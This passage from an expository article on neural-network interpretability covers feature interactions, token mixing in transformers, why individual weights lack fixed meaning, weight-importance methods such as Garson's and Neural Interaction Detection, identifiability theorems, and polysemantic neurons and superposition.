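If f is a sum of separate functions of single features, the terms in Qᵢ cancel and Qᵢ is zero. Di Cecco also proves the converse, provided that every combination of feature values is allowed. If Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of inputs, then replacing xᵢ with the value cᵢ from a fixed reference input c changes f by an amount that depends only on xᵢ. Replacing the features one at a time turns x into c, so f(x) differs from the constant f(c) by a sum of single-feature amounts, and f is additive.

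The usual test from calculus checks whether the slope for one feature changes as another feature increases slightly. It fails for ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The slopes are constant within each piece, and the interactions come from the creases. The four points can lie on different pieces, so Qᵢ detects interactions that this test misses. In the three-unit example above, Qᵢ gives 1 for x₁ and x₃.

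Di Cecco used the average of Qᵢ² both as a measure of interaction and as a penalty during training. In the main experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted California house prices from eight features, with three runs at each setting.

| Strength of penalty | Remaining interaction | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
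| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the squared error by only 0.008, or about 2%. The network could therefore process the inputs mostly separately and perform almost as well.

The penalty increased the error more in a more accurate network. With two hidden layers of 64 units and no penalty, the error was 0.282. A penalty of strength 1 raised it to 0.328, an increase of 16%, compared with 8% for the smaller network. House prices depend on latitude and longitude together, and the larger network seems to have relied more on such interactions. The 91% figure may also include interactions that don't affect test error, since swapping features can create impossible records. For example, combining the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco gives a point in the Pacific.

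On some small datasets, removing interactions improved the predictions. In a test on wine ratings, moderate penalties on interactions reduced the error in all ten runs, which suggests that the network had been fitting joint patterns that didn't hold for new wines. Across six datasets, a penalty of strength 1 removed 74% to 98% of the interaction. The average error fell on two datasets, hardly changed on one and rose on three.

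The initial size of an interaction was a poor predictor of its size after the penalty took effect. In one run on the house-price data, the interactions involving latitude and longitude were the largest at first, but each shrank by a factor of more than 1,300. Those involving average household occupancy started as the smallest but shrank only sixfold and ended up the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between initial and remaining interaction averaged 0.25.

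These results all come from small networks and tabular datasets with at most 13 features. The penalty also samples pairs of training examples, so it can't guarantee that a network is additive on inputs unlike those examples.

### Interactions in larger networks

Large networks have too many input variables for anyone to test every combination, so researchers usually study one prompt or image at a time and hide parts of it. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, chose ten words or phrases from a prompt, or ten patches of an image, and considered all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible parts. They described the network's output as a sum of effects. Some effects apply only when every part in a group is visible, and others apply when at least one is.

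Of the 2,048 possible effects of these two kinds, an average of only 10 to 79 were large enough to matter, depending on the model, and this held even for language models with 14 billion parameters. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Each description covers only one input and its partly hidden versions, and uses 100 numbers to reproduce 1,024 outputs. However, some effects recur across inputs. In a network that detects eyeglasses, a list of 100 effects covered 83% of the important ones found across 50 photographs of faces.

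In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) worked with longer inputs, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words. They hid random sets of words, recorded the model's outputs and fitted decision trees to predict them. About 200 terms from those trees were enough to describe the outputs on a review or a captioned image as faithfully as a fuller set. An additive description stopped improving as they collected more data, while one that included interactions kept improving. Language models therefore combine words in ways that a list of separate word effects cannot capture, but they use very few of the combinations their wiring allows.

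How the interactions are arranged affects how easy a prediction is to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) considers additive models with interaction terms, where every term can be inspected. One way to explain a prediction is to find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever the other features are. In the worst case, finding this set can be too hard for any practical algorithm, even if each term involves only a few features. But if the interacting features fall into small separate groups, the number of rounds of checking grows only in proportion to the number of features.

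### Mixing between tokens

In a transformer, attention also mixes information between positions in a text. After a few layers, the vector (a list of numbers) at the word "bank" may depend on whether "river" appears nearby. Much of the research on this uses BERT, a 2018 language model in which a token's vector can depend on text both before and after it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how sensitive each vector in BERT was to small changes in each input token, and expressed the results as shares that add up to 100%. A token's median share in its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the vector's own token in 30% of cases. Nearby tokens contributed most at every depth, although distant ones gained influence in the later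 layers.

This is heavy mixing, but it doesn't erase the original token. In a sequence of 58 tokens, the experiment's average length, an equal division would give each token only 1.7%. The researchers also trained a linear map, which computes weighted sums of a vector's numbers, to recover the original token from the vector above it. In the last layer, it picked the right token from among those in the same text 93% of the time. Choosing among a few dozen tokens is much easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. Still, the result shows that a vector can depend on an entire passage while keeping information about one token in a form that is simple to read.

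Tracing the mixing through attention is harder. Attention weights, the multipliers in the attention sum, give the share that one vector takes from another. In higher layers those vectors are already mixtures, so a large weight on the position of "river" need not mean much attention to the word itself. The weights also may not be unique. Each unit of attention in BERT, called a head, adds up vectors of 64 numbers. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more than 64 tokens, many different sets of weights generally give exactly the same result.

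In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to trace the input tokens through the layers with two methods. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each route from an input token to a higher-layer vector, then adds up the results for all routes. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the token and the vector. Both methods account for the residual stream by giving the vector it carries forward the same weight as attention.

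Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Both methods did much worse on a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, where their correlations with another measure of importance were 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods rely on many simplifying assumptions.

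Rollout's equal weighting greatly overestimates mixing in BERT, on average. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi et al. (2021) compared the sizes of the vectors that attention adds with those that the residual stream carries forward. Judged by attention weights alone, about 97% of each new vector comes from other tokens. Equal weighting lowers this estimate to 49%. The measured figure averaged 19%, ranging from about 1% to 61%.

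The two studies measure mixing differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that a token's own share is below a third after one layer. Brunner and colleagues measured the influence of every other token separately and added up the sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues added the vectors before measuring their size, so the vectors can partly cancel. Sixty contributions of 1% each make 60% by the first method, but only about 8% by the second if they point in unrelated directions. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the feedforward layers. Small amounts of mixing can also add up across layers. If each of twelve layers kept 81% of what it received, about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer.

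Later methods replaced the assumption of equal weights with measurements. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, estimated each token's contribution from how close its vector was to the layer's output, then combined these estimates across layers as rollout does. Deleting the words their method ranked highest changed predictions more than deleting those ranked highest by standard gradient methods. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the measurement to the feedforward layers. Rollout remains in use, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it only as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden vectors change.

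*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared 21 models and found that in transformers, the vectors at different positions generally stayed distinct up to the output, or became distinct again after growing more alike. This contradicts Abnar and Zuidema's earlier suggestion that vectors in the higher layers might all come to carry similar information.

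The first premise also needs a correction for models that generate text, because each token in these models draws only on the text before it. The vectors at the first token therefore never depend on any other token. For later tokens, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the vectors held in Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The amount grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at a higher level in deeper layers. In a long text, a vector can therefore keep only part of what came before, even though every earlier token can influence it.

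## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

The second premise of the argument is that a weight inside a network has no meaning of its own, because the hidden unit it multiplies has none. A weight might also lack the fixed meaning it has in a logistic regression because a different set of weights gives exactly the same function, because its effect varies from input to input, or because other weights cancel it.

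### Different weights, same function

Two hidden units in the same layer can swap places without changing the output, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. ReLU networks also allow rescaling:

3 ReLU(2x) = ReLU(6x)

Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It contributes 6x when its input x is positive and zero otherwise. The contribution is the same if the weights are 6 and 1, or 0.06 and 100. Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged.

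Rescaling a hidden unit is like changing a unit of measurement. A linear model's weight for height also becomes 100 times smaller if someone records height in centimetres instead of metres. But people know which unit they used for height, whereas nothing outside the network sets a hidden unit's scale. A convention can still set one. When Rolnick and Körding compared networks, they rescaled each unit's weights to a standard length and matched up the units. Reordering and rescaling make weights awkward to compare, but they are a fairly weak reason for calling weights meaningless.

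Layers without an activation function allow much more drastic changes. Here are two ways to compute y = x₁ + x₂ with two hidden units.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ | 3x₁ + 2x₂ |
| h₂ | x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| y | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |

In the second network, y is (3x₁ + 2x₂) − (2x₁ + x₂), which simplifies to x₁ + x₂, so no test of the outputs could distinguish it from the first network. But the weight from x₁ to h₂ is now 2 instead of 0, and the weight on h₂ has the opposite sign. Each hidden unit now mixes both inputs, whereas each one in the first network copies a single input.

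In the notation used earlier, the first network's weight tables are W⁽¹⁾ = [1 0; 0 1] and W⁽²⁾ = [1 1], where a semicolon separates the rows. The second network's are [3 2; 2 1] and [1 −1]. We can make any number of equivalent networks by choosing an invertible table M and replacing W⁽¹⁾ with MW⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ with W⁽²⁾M⁻¹. Only the product W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾ stays the same, because the two changes cancel when the tables are multiplied. Here the product is [1 1], the effect of each input on the output. A linear network is therefore easy to read as a whole even though its individual weights are arbitrary.

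A ReLU between the layers rules out most of these changes, because it acts on each hidden unit separately. But parts of a transformer are linear. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one table of weights, takes a weighted sum of the results and multiplies that sum by another table. Multiplying the first table by any invertible matrix M and the second by the inverse of M leaves the head's output unchanged. In BERT, each head works with 64 numbers, so M has 4,096 entries, and almost any values for those entries would change the weights without changing the model's predictions.

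### The same weight on different inputs

Even when all the weights are fixed, the effect of a given weight can depend on the input. In the XOR network described earlier, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, so the weight from x₁ to h₂ is 1. Lowering it to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.2 when both inputs are 1, but doesn't change the output for the other three input pairs. So even when x₁ is 1, this change affects the output only if x₂ is also 1.

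In a linear model, a small change in w₁ changes the output by that amount times x₁, and the other features make no difference. In a ReLU network, the effect of a small change in the weight from unit i to unit j is a product of three factors:

(activation of i) × (1 if j is active, otherwise 0) × (sum over open routes from j to the output)

Each route in the last factor contributes the product of its weights. All three factors can depend on the entire input, so the same weight could raise the predicted risk for one patient, lower it for another and leave it unchanged for a third.

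### Paths that cancel

The contributions of different routes can have opposite signs. The earlier network has 100 million routes from each input feature to the output. If a coin toss set each weight to +1 or −1 and every unit were active, raising one input by 1 would typically change the output by about 10,000. Ignoring their signs, the contributions would add up to 100 million. Training doesn't set weights at random, but the example shows that we may learn little about the sum from the sizes of the individual contributions.

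Two routes are enough to cancel an input completely. Take the network

y = 3 ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 4) − 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 4)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both hidden units are always active, so the formula simplifies to y = 6x₂. The larger incoming weights belong to x₁, but it has no effect at all. It contributes 2 × 3 = 6 through the first unit and 2 × (−3) = −6 through the second.

### Ranking inputs by their weights

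People have tried to read weights anyway, particularly in ecology and hydrology, where many networks had a single hidden layer and researchers wanted to know which measurements mattered. In 1991 G. David Garson published a method that is still in use. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out its steps:

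1. For each input and hidden unit, multiply the weight into the unit by the unit's weight on the output, and ignore the sign.
2. At each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the total for all inputs, which gives the input's share of that unit.
3. Add up each input's shares across the hidden units and rescale the results so that they sum to 100%.

In the cancelling network, x₁ has products of size 6 at both units and x₂ has products of size 3. Garson's algorithm therefore gives x₁ two thirds of the importance and x₂ one third, although only x₂ affects the output. Kingston and colleagues point out that opposing paths should reduce an input's importance, but that taking absolute values makes them increase it.

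The second step also removes the effect of a unit's outgoing weight, which appears in every product at that unit and so cancels in the division. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output then counts as much as any other. A different version of the formula in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* avoids this by calculating the shares from the incoming weights alone and then multiplying them by the size of the outgoing weight, but the result then depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. In the network y = 3 ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(6x₂), the two inputs have identical effects, but this version gives x₁ 75% of the importance because its unit has the larger outgoing weight. Garson can't fairly be blamed for this, since the S-shaped activation functions common in 1991 don't allow rescaling.

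In 2002, Olden and Jackson proposed keeping the signs of the weights. Their measure multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products, which gives 6 − 6 = 0 for x₁ in the cancelling network and 3 + 3 = 6 for x₂. This is again the product W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾, so it is exact if the activation function is linear, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* treats it as the counterpart of a linear model's coefficients.

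The table gives the share of total importance that each method assigns to x₁. The simplest method, in the first row, adds up the sizes of an input's first-layer weights and ignores the rest of the network.

| Method | y = 3 ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(6x₂) | Cancelling network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights, signs ignored | 25% | 67% |
| Garson, as Kingston and colleagues describe it | 50% | 67% |
| Garson, with outgoing weights kept | 75% | 67% |
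| Olden and Jackson's signed sum | 50% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50% | 0% |

The signed sum also did best on simulated data, where the researchers knew how much each input mattered. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for the signed sum and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm came last, although ecologists used it more than any other method. Later studies still use it, including *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* and, in chemistry, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*.

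Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem of units that switch on and off. If we remove the two 4s from the cancelling network, it becomes

y = 3 ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The weights are the same, so the signed sum for x₁ is still zero. But when x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from −1 to 1 now raises the output from 0 to 6. The 4s were biases, which help determine when each unit is active, and the signed sum does not include them.

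An experiment by Kingston and colleagues may show a similar effect in trained networks. They generated a series in which each value was 0.3 times the previous one, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. One network received only those three earlier values and had no hidden units. Its signed sums were 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, close to the true coefficients. A second network received the last 15 values and had two hidden units. Its signed sums for the three relevant values were much too large, and it had even larger sums, about 3.5 each, for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which the rule does not use. Yet the second network had a slightly lower error, 0.542 against 0.544.

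Kingston and colleagues concluded that the second network had learned the wrong relationship and that this could not be detected from its error. But they also reported that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted. If the second network had responded so strongly to two irrelevant values, its predictions could hardly have stayed that close. More likely, its signed sums overstated its responses. The hidden units had a nonlinear activation function, and a large weight into a unit has little effect where that function is nearly flat.

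Signed sums can still help in choosing inputs. Olden and Jackson suggested shuffling the outcomes at random, retraining the network many times and keeping an input only if its sum was larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. Kingston and colleagues repeated this test, removing inputs and hidden units that failed it, until only significant ones remained. With either of two training methods, this left the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The test compares a combination of weights with what chance would produce, rather than interpreting any single weight, and it requires many rounds of training.

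Warren Sarle, a statistician at the software company SAS, was an early sceptic of such methods. His *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7* (Sarle, 2002) links to a separate page on how to measure an input's importance, because the answer was too long for the list, and to a bibliography with the warning "don't believe everything you read in those papers". On SAS's forum, a customer, rboire, proposed the method in the first row of the table, arguing that the first-layer weights were enough because every input connects to every hidden unit. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, advised against it, referring to Sarle's page for the problems, and added that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her colleague Brett Wujek explained that a first-layer weight is one small part of a function nested inside the functions of later layers. He recommended training a decision tree on the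 network's outputs instead, an approach similar to those of Craven and of Frosst and Hinton.

Modern software still offers both measures. The guide to NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, favors the signed sum but warns against comparing its values between models. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* extends the signed sum to networks with several layers, but acknowledges that no importance measure is a gold standard.

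### Neural Interaction Detection

Weights can also help to find interactions. In 2017 Tsang and colleagues introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which ranks possible interactions using only the trained weights. It relies on their proof that features can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit. For a set I of features, NID computes

strength(I) = Σ zᵢ × (smallest |weight| from a feature in I to unit i), summed over the first-layer units i

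The number zᵢ measures how much unit i could influence the output. It is the product of the weights' absolute values along each route from the unit to the output, summed over all routes. Since ReLU never makes a change larger, zᵢ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's activation. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights by some number and divides zᵢ by the same number, so the strength, which is their product, stays the same.

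Taking the smallest weight makes sense because two features can't interact in a unit that receives only one of them. If one weight is near zero, making the other larger should add little to the interaction. Tsang and colleagues checked this by fitting a quadratic formula to a single ReLU unit with two inputs. The coefficient of x₁x₂ was almost proportional to the smaller of the two weights, and the ratio between them varied by less than 20%. In tests, the minimum also recovered more true interactions than averages and other ways of combining the weights.

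To look for interactions among more than two features, NID sorts the features at each hidden unit by the size of their weights and considers the top two, then the top three, and so on. With ten features, this gives nine candidate sets per unit, out of 1,013 possible. NID then adds the highest-ranked interactions to an additive model one at a time until the model stops improving on data kept out of training.

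Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten artificial functions of ten features, using networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. They scored each method by its AUC for distinguishing interacting pairs of features from other pairs. NID averaged 0.92. Additive Groves, which compares decision-tree models with and without each interaction, averaged 0.87 and took far longer to run. Three other statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76. For the ordinary network, much of the lead over Additive Groves comes from one function, without which the averages are about 0.92 and 0.90. Even so, the result is impressive for a method that ranks pairs without using the network's outputs.

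On California house prices, the highest-ranked interaction was between longitude and latitude, as one would expect. Adding two interactions to the additive model closed 99% of its accuracy gap with the full network. On a task of telling the letters A to M from N to Z, NID found a single interaction involving all 16 features. This may be correct, but it doesn't explain much about how the network recognises letters.

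NID ignores signs, so it can report interactions that cancel. In the network that simplifies to y = 6x₂, both hidden units have a zᵢ of 3 and a smallest weight of 1, so NID gives the interaction between x₁ and x₂ a strength of 6, although the true interaction is zero. NID can also miss interactions, because it looks for shared features only in the first hidden layer. In the earlier three-unit example, x₁ and x₃ are first combined in the second layer, so NID gives their interaction a strength of zero even though they do interact. The penalties used in training probably help by shrinking unneeded weights, which leaves fewer paths that have to cancel. Tsang and colleagues also reported that the method often mistakes x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ for a three-way interaction, and that correlated features can produce false interactions or hide true ones.

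Weights therefore do contain usable information about what a network computes. But NID extracts that information by combining every weight in the network, and its result describes a set of input features rather than the meaning of any one weight.

### When the function fixes the weights

For some networks, the function determines the weights apart from their order and simple changes of scale or sign. This is a strong objection to the claim that many different weights give the same function.

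Héctor Sussmann proved the first result of this kind in 1992. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and a tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues restate his conditions in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026). Every hidden unit must have at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight. No two units may have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. A network that meets these conditions is called irreducible because no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function (*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, 2020).

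If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they must have the same number of hidden units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and the signs. The signs can differ because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), so reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. An irreducible network with two hidden units therefore has exactly eight equivalent versions. If two networks agree throughout any small region of inputs, they agree everywhere. Weights drawn at random satisfy Sussmann's conditions with probability 1.

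Charles Fefferman later extended the result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), this was the first such theorem for multilayer networks. Fefferman's proof extends the network's output function to complex numbers and recovers the weights from the pattern of points where the extended function breaks down. The theorem needs extra conditions; for example, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* excludes networks in which the ratio of certain weights is a fraction with a denominator below a set limit. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* replaces such conditions with minimal ones for tanh.

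For ReLU networks, Rolnick and Körding showed how to recover the weights in practice, using only the outputs. The creases in a ReLU network's output are the places where some hidden unit switches on or off. The method works as follows:

1. Move along many lines through the space of inputs and find the points where the slope of the output suddenly changes. Each of these points lies on a crease.
2. Test which creases are completely straight. These belong to the first hidden layer, since a first-layer unit switches where a weighted sum of the inputs plus its bias equals zero. The equation of the crease gives the unit's weights and bias, up to a common factor.
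3. Follow the other creases until they bend. A crease from a later layer bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer, because the earlier unit has just started or stopped contributing. The amount of bending gives the weight between the two units.

They proved that this method recovers a network of any depth, with rare exceptions, if the creases of every two connected units cross and each crease marks a real change in the function. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. Some of the networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits. All were small, with only 10 units in each layer except the one under study. In the second layer, the method sometimes missed a small share of the weights, and adding noise to the outputs would make it fail.

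Some weights are impossible to recover because the function doesn't determine them. Consider a network with one input:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

u = ReLU(w h₁ + h₂)

If w is −1, u is zero whenever x is positive and −x whenever x is negative. u would be the same if w were 0 or −100, because w only matters when h₁ is active, and u is then inactive for any w that isn't positive. Rolnick and Körding pointed out that cases like this are not vanishingly rare among ReLU networks, unlike the exceptions to Sussmann's theorem.

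*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes a result by Grillo and Montúfar for fully connected ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. Every such design has settings of the weights where the only small changes that preserve the function are rescalings, one per hidden unit. The network with four layers of 100 units has 30,901 weights and biases and 400 hidden units. For suitable settings, the function therefore determines all but 400 of these numbers, and a convention about scale can fix the rest. Training isn't guaranteed to find such settings. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that no general description of the changes that preserve the function was known for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

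The theorems also concern networks whose outputs are exactly equal. Bioli and colleagues caution that two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights. But they prove that if a sequence of tanh networks with one hidden layer approaches the function of an irreducible network with the same number of hidden units, the weights in the sequence can't grow without limit. Combined with Sussmann's theorem, this means that the weights must approach those of the irreducible network, up to order and sign. The result doesn't establish how close the outputs must be before the weights are close, and two training runs on the same data usually produce functions that differ at least slightly.

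### Determined but not meaningful

The uniqueness results show that a network's weights are not always arbitrary. For many networks, the function determines the weights almost completely, apart from harmless changes in the order and scale of the units. Weights in the linear parts of a transformer are an exception, as are weights like w above.

However, a weight can have only one value that works and still be impossible to interpret by itself. Applying Rolnick and Körding's method to a network that recognises digits would produce a copy of its weights, which the network's owner already had and could not use to explain its decisions. The effect of a uniquely determined weight can also still change with the input or cancel against other paths.

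In the XOR network, the output weight on h₂ is −2. From this number alone, we can tell only that the output falls as h₂ rises. Once we know that h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, we can see that the weight subtracts 2 in that case, which cancels the 2 from h₁. The second premise is therefore right that a weight has no meaning in isolation, but the assumption that the quantity it multiplies can't have one is too strong. If people can work out what hidden units or combinations of them represent, they can also interpret the weights between them.

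## Neurons, directions and superposition: looking for the unit of meaning

The third premise of the argument from feature mixing is that if weights can't serve as the network's units of meaning, nothing else can. The two obvious alternatives to weights are single hidden units (neurons) and directions. The activations of a layer with 256 units are a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space has one number for each unit. Multiplying each activation by the direction's number for that unit and adding up the results measures how far the point lies along the direction. A single unit is also a direction, with a 1 for that unit and zeros for the rest.

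### Are single units special?

Early studies interpreted a hidden unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for a shared feature. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to random directions in the space of activations. In a network that read handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit all had a round lower stroke, but the images furthest along a random direction also shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, a photograph classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in the whole space, and that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting it.

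Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count:

1. They gathered images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, such as colours, materials, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was among its highest 0.5%.
3. They compared the marked area with the area labelled for each concept, dividing the area in both by the area in either.
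4. If the best match scored above 0.04, the unit counted as a detector of that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

Researchers randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. The next layer can undo a rotation, so the network could still make exactly the same predictions, but the rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports large drops in detected concepts for versions of AlexNet trained on two other image collections.

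The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because their tests differ. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a person could see a resemblance among about ten extreme images. Many directions could pass this test, since an image probably needs a few very strong features to lie far along any direction, and images that share strong features look alike. Network Dissection required a match with one particular concept over a large set of images. A direction that mixes several concepts will usually fail that test. Both studies agree that a layer's information doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but Network Dissection shows that, in this layer, single units are easier to interpret than random directions.

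Network Dissection's threshold score of 0.04 is low, and a unit that responds to something missing from the list gets no credit. Human raters accepted an earlier, human-written description for 194 of the layer's 256 units. Among those 194, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. A readable unit may also matter little to the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task, although altering some readable units does change what a network does.

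*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual units can be meaningful in some layers. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units during training. The paper says such a layer has a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no such function, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

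### Neurons with several meanings

Even where the axes are special, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in an image classifier that was most strongly activated by a hybrid image of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Elhage and colleagues found that some units in the models they studied matched a single feature, but that such units seemed rare in large language models.

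One possible reason is that the network uses a distributed representation, in which each feature is spread over several units and each unit helps to represent several features. Craven made this point in 1996. Two units are enough for an example:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals x₁, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals x₂. Each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the other, so anyone who knew the directions could read both features without error. Error-free reading is not possible in general when there are more features than units.

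### Three features in two units

Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has units, as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read feature 1, we measure how far h lies along w₁, which gives

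x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU applied to each reading removes some of it.

| Features present | Activations | Three readings | After ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, the result is the same as when none are. The units are polysemantic. The second, for example, is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3.

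How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The layer could instead give two features a unit each and always output the average value, p, for the third, with an error of p(1 − p). Superposition has the smaller error whenever p is below one third. If each feature is present half the time, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.25 without it. If each is present 5% of the time, superposition reduces the error from 0.048 to about 0.004, a factor of 12.

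Elhage and colleagues found that training makes this choice by itself. Their small networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tried to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The error counted more for some features than for others. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the share of the time that each feature was absent:

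- When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

The same network without the ReLU never used superposition. In that network, both positive and negative interference add error. In the triangle example, removing the ReLU leaves an error of 0.5 even when only one feature is present. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as the other features are absent, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Even with superposition, a network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same design with equally important features, describes a partial stage in which some features overlap and the network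 drops others.

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A layer with a thousand units could therefore hold many more than a thousand rare features with little interference. However, these experiments used artificial data with features chosen by the researchers, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far the results would carry over to real networks.

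### Superposition is different from feature mixing

Feature mixing concerns how many inputs a unit depends on, whereas superposition concerns how many features share it. Either can occur without the other.

The second hidden unit of the XOR network mixes both inputs but has one clear meaning, that both are 1. There is no superposition.

Suppose a network's only input is a person's age, and it computes whether the person is an infant, a teenager or over 80. It could store these three features in two units, using the directions from the triangle. Each unit would then be polysemantic, even though the network has only one input. Since nobody belongs to two of these groups, the interference would never cause an error.

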